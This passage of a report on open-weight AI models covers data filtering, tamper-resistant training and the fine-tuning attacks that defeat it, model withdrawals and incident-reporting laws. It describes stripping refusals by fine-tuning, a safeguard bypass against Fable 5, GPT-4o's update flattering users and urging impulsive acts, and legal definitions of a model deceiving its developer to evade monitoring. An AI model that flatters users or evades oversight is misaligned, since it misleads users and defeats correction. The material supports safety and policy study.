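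Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues think the evidence supports it for whole fields of science or engineering but counts against it for narrower topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference lies in how models learn. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in its training data.

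Filtering is difficult in computer security because people who maintain server software need the same knowledge to find vulnerabilities as people who attack it. A filter that removed this knowledge would make the model useless to maintainers too. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unresolved questions in research on filtering. It may be the most important of those questions for models that Meta promotes for coding.

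Results in practice have also been less encouraging than the experiments. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one version of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. They add that model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed, which makes it hard to say why one attempt works and another fails. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering but have not published the details of their methods and results. The institute still ranks curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Its researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement is not independent, but the team published its models, so others can test the result by attacking them.

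### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training, which is very expensive for a large model. Many researchers have therefore looked for a defence that a developer can add to a finished model. Tamper-resistant training aims to change the model so that harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or does so much damage that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen such defences and sorted them by which outcome they aim for.

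PATCHER, which a team largely from Tsinghua University presented in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), belongs to the first group. The developer rehearses an attack on its own model and then trains the model to stay safe despite it. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps.
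2. It subtracts the original weights from the altered ones. The difference, δ, records how far the attack moved each weight, and in which direction.
3. It returns to the original model and trains it for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it stands and with δ added to its weights.

If θ stands for the model's weights and L for how badly the model does at giving safe answers, the third step tries to make this quantity small:

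α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

The number α sets how much the attacked version counts. The team chose 0.5, which weights the two versions equally, because training became unstable when only the attacked version counted. They ran fifteen rounds. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every small adjustment of the model, so the simulated attacks had to be short. PATCHER uses each δ a thousand times but still takes about 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

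The team then attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. With ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 56 percent of the requests in one standard test, compared with 18 percent with PATCHER. That is a large improvement, but a model that answers almost one harmful request in five is not safe. The advantage shrank when the attack used examples from a collection unlike the one in the rehearsals. In the worst case, the rates were 71 percent with PATCHER and 76 percent with ordinary training.

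The paper's mathematics helps to explain why such defences have limits. During training, the developer simulates an attack to estimate which changes to the weights would help the model survive a real one. The paper derives an upper bound on the error in that estimate. The bound rises with the length of the real attack and with the number of steps by which it exceeds the simulated one. A loose bound does not prove that a defence will fail, but an attacker can choose to train for longer than the developer simulated before release.

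### What outsiders find

Casper and colleagues compared inventors' claims about these defences with the results of other researchers' attacks. The inventors often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can process sixteen examples or more, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, though two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that most of it is real.

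Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model at three speeds, for 72 runs in all. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release, with an average rise of 0.372. In the fastest runs on one of Meta's Llama models, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

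In most runs, the defences only delayed the attack. One defence, however, kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost some of its general ability, which is a partial success for the defence because the attacker is left with a less capable model.

Hossain and colleagues instead varied the attacks, testing 21 models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective settings of each attack and counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on the same scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, TAR had cut the model's score on the knowledge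 test from about 45 percent to 18, partly because the model no longer answered in the required format, and few developers would release a model in that condition.

The defences worked better against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 after they adjusted its settings. On another model, it cut harmfulness only to 0.41. Such protection could still help a company whose training data contains a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. It would not stop someone who wanted a harmful model, since no defence in the study withstood the full-strength attack.

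Both studies appeared before PATCHER, so neither tested it. Its 2,000 steps would be well beyond what outsiders had confirmed for earlier defences, but those defences also did well in their inventors' own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, says that such safeguards remain hard to evaluate reliably, so their effectiveness against real attacks is uncertain.

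### A promise with a number in it

A developer that promises "Users will not be able to remove our safeguards" is making a promise about what strangers will do with a file it no longer controls. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a developer can only hope to make this onerous. Such a promise would probably fail within days of release.

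A developer can instead promise that it has made the safeguard harder to remove by a measured amount. For example, it could state that its model withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on a named collection of harmful text, with its score on a named test staying below a given level, while an ordinary version of the same model failed after 50 steps. The developer has to attack its own model before release to produce those figures. The statement can remain true without the developer controlling anyone's copy, and outsiders who have the weights can repeat the attack. If they follow the same recipe and the safeguard fails after 300 steps, they have shown that the claim is false.

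A developer could make a defence look strong by testing it against a weak attack. Zloczower and colleagues undermined most of the defences they tested by changing only the length of the attack. To make a useful claim, a developer would therefore report results for several lengths and kinds of attack, along with how much the defence reduced the model's other abilities. The developer would also report whether the model can use dangerous material that a user supplies in the prompt, since *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model can resist fine-tuning attacks and still use such material.

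Even an honest figure becomes less useful over time. If someone finds a cheaper attack a year later, the developer's statement about the old attack is still true, but people can no longer use it to judge how safe the model is. A developer that hosts its model could change its screening the same day. An open-weight developer can publish a new figure, but that won't make the copies people already have any harder to alter.

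The PyTorch team's statement that extra training made Muse Spark Open "more robust against misuse" is the right kind of claim, because it describes work Meta did before release and does not promise that the safeguards will last. But the team doesn't specify how much more robust the model is, or against which kinds of misuse. Without a number, an outsider who removed the safeguards in an afternoon could not show that the statement was false.

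## Withdrawing a model

When a safeguard fails badly enough, a developer may decide that nobody should use the model. Withdrawing, pulling or recalling a model can mean any of four acts, and a developer that has published the weights can perform only some of them.

| Act | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | The developer can cut off every user | The developer can close its own service, but other hosts and downloaded copies keep running |
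| Restore an earlier version | The developer can switch every user back | The developer can put the earlier version on its official page, and users decide whether to switch |
| Remove the official download | There is normally no download to remove | The developer can do this within minutes |
| Eliminate copies | The developer can delete them, unless someone has leaked or stolen the weights | Nobody can do this reliably |

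News reports that a company has "deleted" an open-weight model usually mean that it has removed only the official download, not the copies people have already made.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew hosted models

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o by restoring an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers, and for this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

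OpenAI monitored use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, and users did not have to install anything.

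The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. OpenAI now concedes that its tests won't catch every problem and that real use helps it find more.

Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. It had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

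According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic suspended it. The new classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

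Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it objected that one narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, the suspension did little to improve security, while customers who had built on Fable lost access to it on a Friday evening with almost no warning. A developer that can withdraw a model can also be mistakenly ordered to withdraw it, a risk that people running a downloaded model don't face.

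If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the Tuesday, the government's order would have come too late to stop anyone who had downloaded them by Friday. At the average download rate for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer, people would have downloaded the weights more than 13,000 times in those three days. Probably far fewer people could run a model like Fable than could run the compressed Muse Glimmer, but any of them could pass on a copy.

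### Meta's attempt to contain LLaMA

*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that on 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, the full package appeared as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

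When Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its decision to share the model with researchers. Meta also tried to contain the copies. Users had put the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on Hugging Face. The owners of both sites respond to legal notices. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

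In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the project and every copy other users had made on the site, 403 repositories in all. Some of these may have held only tools for getting the model, without the weights, since Meta complained of "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. The notice could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own machines. In June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Zuckerberg how Meta was changing its policies in light of LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

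Meta had tried to contain the weights of the earlier version, but six weeks after that letter it released the next version under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), which let others copy and redistribute the model on set terms.

This change also made future takedowns harder. Meta could call public copies of LLaMA unauthorised because it had given nobody permission to distribute them. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and distribute the model. If Meta later decided that Glimmer was dangerous, it could ask GitHub to remove other people's copies, but it could not claim copyright infringement against anyone who had kept to the licence's few conditions.

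### Two models that outlived their official pages

Microsoft acted much faster than Meta. On 15 April 2024 its researchers announced WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it within hours because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to a report by The Information that Slashdot relayed. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. WizardLM's Discord channel also appeared to contain a link to several copies, according to Android Authority.

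OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, launched WizardLM-2 at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available, and its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* invited readers to try it. Two years later, in May 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* still offered the model under Microsoft's name at 62 cents per million tokens and ranked it 240th on the service that week. A third-party copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, was still online in July 2026. Hosts may have felt free to keep the model because the skipped test does not show that it was dangerous.

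The reason for concern was much clearer with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's index of images, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators, contained links to sexual images of children. The report also named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. LAION took the index down immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, after deleting more than 2,000 links. Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it, so David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for their withdrawal.

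Runway had published the model on Hugging Face and left it there until late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company removed the page a few days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked why the model was still public. Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

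Other users soon uploaded copies of the withdrawn model. One page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is labeled an "archival re-upload" and states that its file has the same hash as Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. DeepInfra's *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5* shows that a commercial host was still offering the model in September 2025.

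Runway's decision caused some trouble for people whose software fetched the model from the official page. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told them to use a different copy, which could be as simple as changing a name in one line of code. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the page for another copy, includes the new line.

### What removal still achieves

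How much a removal reduces use is hard to measure because Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each page. Hugging Face recorded 9,410 downloads in a month in spring 2025 for one page whose name suggests that it holds Stable Diffusion 1.5. Another re-upload, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, had three in a month in 2026. Demand therefore outlasted the official page, though some copies attract almost nobody. Calculating how many downloads Runway prevented would require the total for all copies before and after the removal.

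The page with 9,410 downloads also has an empty description. A model's official page normally explains the model's limits and risks. When the developer removes that page, users may end up with a copy that lacks this information.

A larger count comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from the companies that process its payments. People had used the site's models to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai gave the uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and its users organised to save them. More than 5,000 later turned up on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found. Giving notice is fair to honest users, but in this case it also gave people time to make copies. (Microsoft gave no notice and still lost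 control of WizardLM-2, so secrecy is no solution either.)

Removing a model probably does most to stop people who were only mildly interested in it. They may give up when an old link leads to a dead page, but someone who wants the model for a crime will search for another copy. Removal could be more effective for very large models. Few people can run a model as large as Muse Spark Open themselves, so if the main hosts agreed to drop it, most of its users would lose practical access, though a group with its own hardware would not.

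Hosts don't have to agree, as OctoAI showed. But they are businesses with customers and reputations, so pressure sometimes works. Civitai changed its rules because of its payment processors, and Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5 a few days after a researcher asked about it. Pressure is much less likely to work on anonymous users who share a model by torrent.

A removal can also warn people if the developer gives the reason. The WizardLM team named the test it had not run, so anyone with a copy knew what to check. The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was described as a "planned deprecation", so a company that had built a product on the model would not have learned about the child abuse images from that description.

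Some people keep withdrawn models for good reasons. The owner of the archival page wants the old version of Stable Diffusion for testing, and researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments.

### A withdrawal promise with a deadline

An open-weight developer that promises to recall a dangerous model is promising something it can't do. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the Drupal software project argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. A developer controls its own pages and its own letters to hosts, so it could make a narrower promise:

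- Within 24 hours of deciding that a published model is too dangerous, it will remove the weights from every page it controls and publish the reason.
- Within 48 hours, it will ask every host it knows of to stop offering the model, and send them the hashes of the official files.
- Within a month, it will publish a list of the hosts it contacted and what each of them did.

Outsiders could check all of this, and none of it is hard to do. OpenAI restored GPT-4o across ChatGPT in about 24 hours, and restoring a model is much harder than deleting a page. Meta has already named seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open, so it could write to all of them in an afternoon.

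The hashes would let hosts find exact copies automatically, but not altered ones. For example, the archival page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 offers Runway's original file alongside a version that stores the weights in a more compact format, and a search for the original's hash would miss that version.

The deadline starts only when the developer decides that the model is too dangerous, so a company could avoid breaking the promise by never making that decision. To prevent this, the company would also have to say in advance what would force the decision, such as a given score on a named test of how much the model helps with cyberattacks.

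Tse and colleagues provide something like that trigger. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a model enters the red zone when it crosses set limits in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a developer reclassifies a model as red after publishing it, they call for "ecosystem-level responses" but set no deadline for the developer to take down the official copies or tell the hosts. Z.AI publishes models and helped write the framework, so the framework comes close to a developer's own commitment, but without a deadline nobody could show that Z.AI had acted too late.

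Runway also had no published deadline for withdrawing a model. It removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 about eight months after the Stanford report. Critics could say that this was far too slow, but they could not point to a deadline that Runway had missed.

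## Incident response once copies are out of reach

Recalling a model is an extreme response to a fault. More often, the developer wants people to keep using the model, so it has to find out what went wrong, fix the fault and tell the people affected, a process engineers call incident response.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise drug charts. The model occasionally writes milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold error, and a nurse notices one of these errors just before giving a patient a fatal dose. Nobody meant any harm, and the hospital wants the fault fixed as much as the developer does.

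### From the first report to the last warning

A developer that hosts the model may notice the error before anyone complains. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend by monitoring its use. If the hospital runs a downloaded copy, the developer finds out only when somebody tells it or describes the error in public. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which Partnership on AI produced from a 2024 workshop with GitHub, recommends that developers watch forums and social media for discussion of their models. Tse and colleagues also suggest tracking abuse of similar hosted models, which hints at what people do with downloaded ones, and using technical tools to monitor published derivatives. They admit that neither method makes up for the missing usage data, and they cite Meta's safety framework as an acknowledgement that monitoring after release is underdeveloped.

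When a model makes a mistake at a hospital, a developer that hosts the model can look for the cause by rerunning the conversation with the same model version, system prompt and filters, provided its contract with the hospital lets it keep logs. An open-weight developer has to ask the hospital for all of these, and the hospital may refuse to send a patient's chart. The developer also has to ask whether the hospital fine-tuned the model or bought it from a supplier that fine-tuned and compressed it. If the official weights make the same mistake with the same chart, the fault was there at release. If they don't, a later change probably caused it. Open weights help here because a university laboratory can run this test without waiting for the developer.

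A developer that hosts its own model can contain the problem by blocking summaries of drug charts until it has a fix. An open-weight developer can take down its official download and ask other hosts to stop offering the model, but it faces the same limits that Microsoft and Runway did. The hospital can stop using its own copy, but only if it hears about the fault.

The warning is therefore the most useful thing an open-weight developer can offer, but it is hard to deliver. A hosted developer has a list of customers and can search its logs for other hospitals that received the same error. An open-weight developer can post a notice on the model's page and write to the hosts it knows. A supplier that downloaded the model last year and sold it to forty hospitals may never look at that page again. Even if the supplier sees the notice, it has to pass the warning on, and it may not want to tell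 its customers that its product is dangerous.

### A fix that users can decline

OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt for everyone in one night, but an open-weight developer has to train a corrected version, publish it and hope that people switch. Tse and colleagues say that such updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, which nothing guarantees. They also worry that when many products are built on a few base models, a fault can make all of those products fail in the same way at once.

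Even honest users have reasons to put off an update. The hospital's supplier fine-tuned the old version, so it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one, compress the result and test it again. As a shortcut, it could subtract the old official weights from the new ones and add the difference to its own model. That might carry the correction across, but the supplier would have to test the model to be sure. The new version may also phrase its answers differently and break the software that reads them.

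Unlike users who want the update, a fraudster has a reason to keep the old version if the update removes a flaw that made the model easy to misuse. New versions can therefore help a lot with accidents but very little with deliberate misuse.

Open-source software has the same problem, since its maintainers can't force anyone to install an update either. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over servers running Log4j, a small logging component inside a huge number of Java programs. The maintainers published a corrected version, and the flaw got a public identifier, CVE-2021-44228, and an advisory listing the affected versions. Many programs came without a list of their components, so companies often didn't know whether they used Log4j, and many took months to update. But they could find out whether they were exposed by scanning their systems for the files of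 the affected versions.

Scanning for known files works less well on modified models. A hash identifies only exact copies, and a derivative's name can omit any reference to its parent, as Optime 30B's does. Even a supplier that knows which model it started from can't be certain that its own version has the fault. A program either contained Log4j's faulty code or didn't, but fine-tuning might reduce a model's confusion about units, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

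Tse and colleagues mention research that maps public models into a searchable atlas, which could help people find models descended from a faulty one. A developer could help right away by publishing test prompts with its notice. The supplier could then run fifty drug charts through its own derivative and count the errors, no matter how the weights had changed. For a misuse flaw, though, test prompts would show attackers exactly what to type, and people who kept the old version would remain exposed permanently.

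### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites adversarial tests of R1 and similar models showing that techniques for bypassing their safeguards were developing quickly. It also reports that DeepSeek released a major update to R1 within months, but describes the update as a performance improvement, not a repair.

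On 17 September 2025, almost eight months after R1's release, DeepSeek's researchers published a paper on the model in *Nature*. Tse and colleagues cite the paper for the point that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak the model. They also call its peer review good practice, which is fair, since few developers submit their models to peer review.

DeepSeek could add a filter to its own app whenever it learned of a new jailbreak, but not to the copies people had downloaded in January. Neither the update nor the paper changed those files. R1 is an imperfect example, because almost every model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks and DeepSeek never had a single bug to patch. But flaws in language models are often like this, which is one reason the methods that worked for Log4j don't easily apply to them.

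### Three reporting laws

Developers can still be legally required to report incidents after publishing a model's weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, by the drafters of the EU's code of practice, explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

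The serious incidents listed in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) include a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Harm counts even if the model caused it indirectly. The hospital's near miss would not count by itself, because nobody was hurt.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that the Act's narrow exception for open-source models covers technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, but not incident reporting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes clear that the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of smaller models have no duty under this part of the Act to report incidents, whether their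 weights are open or closed.

The final Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. According to act legal, a signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

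California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), closely follows California's. Neither law exempts open weights, and both define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits an open-weight release well.

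| | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed for a model to be covered | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What starts the clock | The developer becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
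| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Where the report goes | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller developers of covered models also have to report, but these penalties don't apply to them.

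The thresholds exclude many models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, so Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and about 560 trillion to reach the American one. The second figure is hard to believe for such a small model, so both state laws probably exclude Glimmer, even though people have downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

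### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", which both define in the same four ways:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
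- Someone loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of models that stay with their developers. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone may download, and a licence like Apache 2.0 lets everyone alter them. The developer also doesn't monitor a copy running on a stranger's computer, so there is no monitoring to evade. The incidents that still apply to downloaded copies are mostly mass harm and deadly losses of control.

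The threshold for mass harm is high. If the GTG-1002 group had run its espionage campaign on a downloaded model, the campaign probably would not have qualified, because people approved the attacks and no one has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The hospital's error would not have qualified even if the patient had died, unless a court accepted that a wrong unit in a summary counted as a loss of control.

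### When nobody tells the developer

Suppose that in March 2027 someone instructs a downloaded copy of a covered model to attack a power grid without supervision, and it destroys equipment worth $2 billion. The grid's investigators find the attacker's software in June and identify the model, but they don't publish their findings until 1 September. The developer reads them that morning.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must report to the EU's AI Office by 3 September, since ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day limit runs from when a signatory becomes aware. New York's deadline is 4 September, and California's is 16 September. A developer could meet all three deadlines and still be reporting six months after the attack. If the investigators had never identified the model, the developer could have stayed silent without breaching any of these deadlines,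 because none of the time limits would have started.

A hosted developer might also have missed the attack, but it would have had the requests on its own computers in March. If it had found them, the deadline would have started running then. The laws set the same deadline for both developers, but the hosted developer is far more likely to have to meet it.

New York's wording is a little tougher than California's, because a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision about what happened. It has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, though this still depends on the company learning the facts. The EU's rules have a similar limit, and act legal describes the duty as one to report what the developer knows and mark any missing information. The Code also calls for a root-cause analysis that includes what the user typed and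 how the model replied, which an open-weight developer can supply only if someone else kept a record.

The Code does, however, require signatories to look for incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and others clear ways to report incidents to them. A developer that never looked could therefore fall short of the Code even if it knew of no incidents. The American laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they set no minimum for monitoring, so each company decides how hard to look.

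The reporting duties were not meant to make up for everything a developer loses by publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues say the Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, good documentation and telling users about the risks. That approach is sensible, but because so much misuse may go unseen, a short list of reported incidents is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

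### Who else can report

A defender of open weights could reply that the developer doesn't need logs, because other people can tell it what has gone wrong. Researchers can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as they like, hosts can monitor their customers, and governments can investigate crimes. Together, they may learn more than any one company could from its own service.

Both state laws require developers of covered models to publish a way to contact them, and members of the public can also report critical safety incidents directly to the state. Partnership on AI recommends that developers, hosts and app makers set up secure channels for reports and contribute anonymised cases to the AI Incident Database, a shared public collection. Pooling cases may reveal a pattern that no single company would have noticed, such as three hospitals in different countries reporting the same mistake about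 units.

These channels probably work best for accidents. The hospital knows which product it uses, its supplier should know which model the product contains, and both want the problem fixed. The channels work less well for deliberate misuse, since the attacker won't report it and the victim often doesn't know which model was involved. Partnership on AI also cautions that a reporting channel depends on people knowing about it and being willing to use it.

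Hosts are the most likely to notice misuse, because they can see conversations that the original developer can't. But the state laws require whoever trained the model to report incidents, not whoever runs it. If Muse Spark Open is above the American threshold, Meta would have to report a critical safety incident that it discovered, but Together AI, which serves the model to customers, would not, even if it saw the incident first. A host could still tell Meta voluntarily. Sites that only offer downloads have less to report. Partnership on AI points out that a site can enforce its rules through user logins, which gives it more control over people who upload models than over people who download them.

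Software advisories are public so that everyone who uses a faulty component can act on them. California and New York instead exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. Some secrecy is justified because others could use a detailed report to repeat an attack. But a supplier could not learn from a yearly summary that its derivative model is faulty.

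The state offices may share incident reports with other parts of government, but neither law requires them to tell the developer what a member of the public has reported. A researcher could report an incident to California and assume that the developer's 15 days had begun, even though the developer had not heard about it. Anyone who wants the 15 days to begin should also write to the developer.

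## Promises that have to be kept before release

An open-weight developer can do far more to prevent harm in the weeks before release, while nobody else has the model, than by reporting incidents afterward. It can test the model, let outsiders test it, publish the results, and compare them with limits it set in advance. It can then withhold the weights if the results are bad enough.

None of these promises requires control over other people's copies. Anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but it takes an expert to judge whether the tests were any good. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the hardest to check, because the public rarely hears about models that a company decided not to release. It helps if the company publishes its limit for release beforehand, because people can then compare the model's scores with it.

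Hosted developers make the same promises, but they can still fix a model after release. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and the company fixed it within days. Suppose that tests before release miss ten of every hundred dangerous faults. A hosted developer that monitors how people use its models might find and fix eight of those ten before they do serious harm, leaving two. An open-weight developer may learn of the same eight, but it cannot remove them from the copies people already have, so all ten remain. To match the hosted developer, its tests would have to miss only two in every hundred.

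An open-weight developer also has more to gain from waiting, because it can publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. However, waiting also delays access for honest users.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to turn the model into the most dangerous version an attacker could make. Developers of other open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI took a different approach because refusal tests cover only the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it.

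The team imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

The team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the answers it tried complied with unsafe requests. Afterward, the model refused almost none of these requests and did as well as before on general tests.

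For biology, the team trained the model to search the web and gave it questions from the field. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could search the web here too, but the team blocked sites that gave away solutions.

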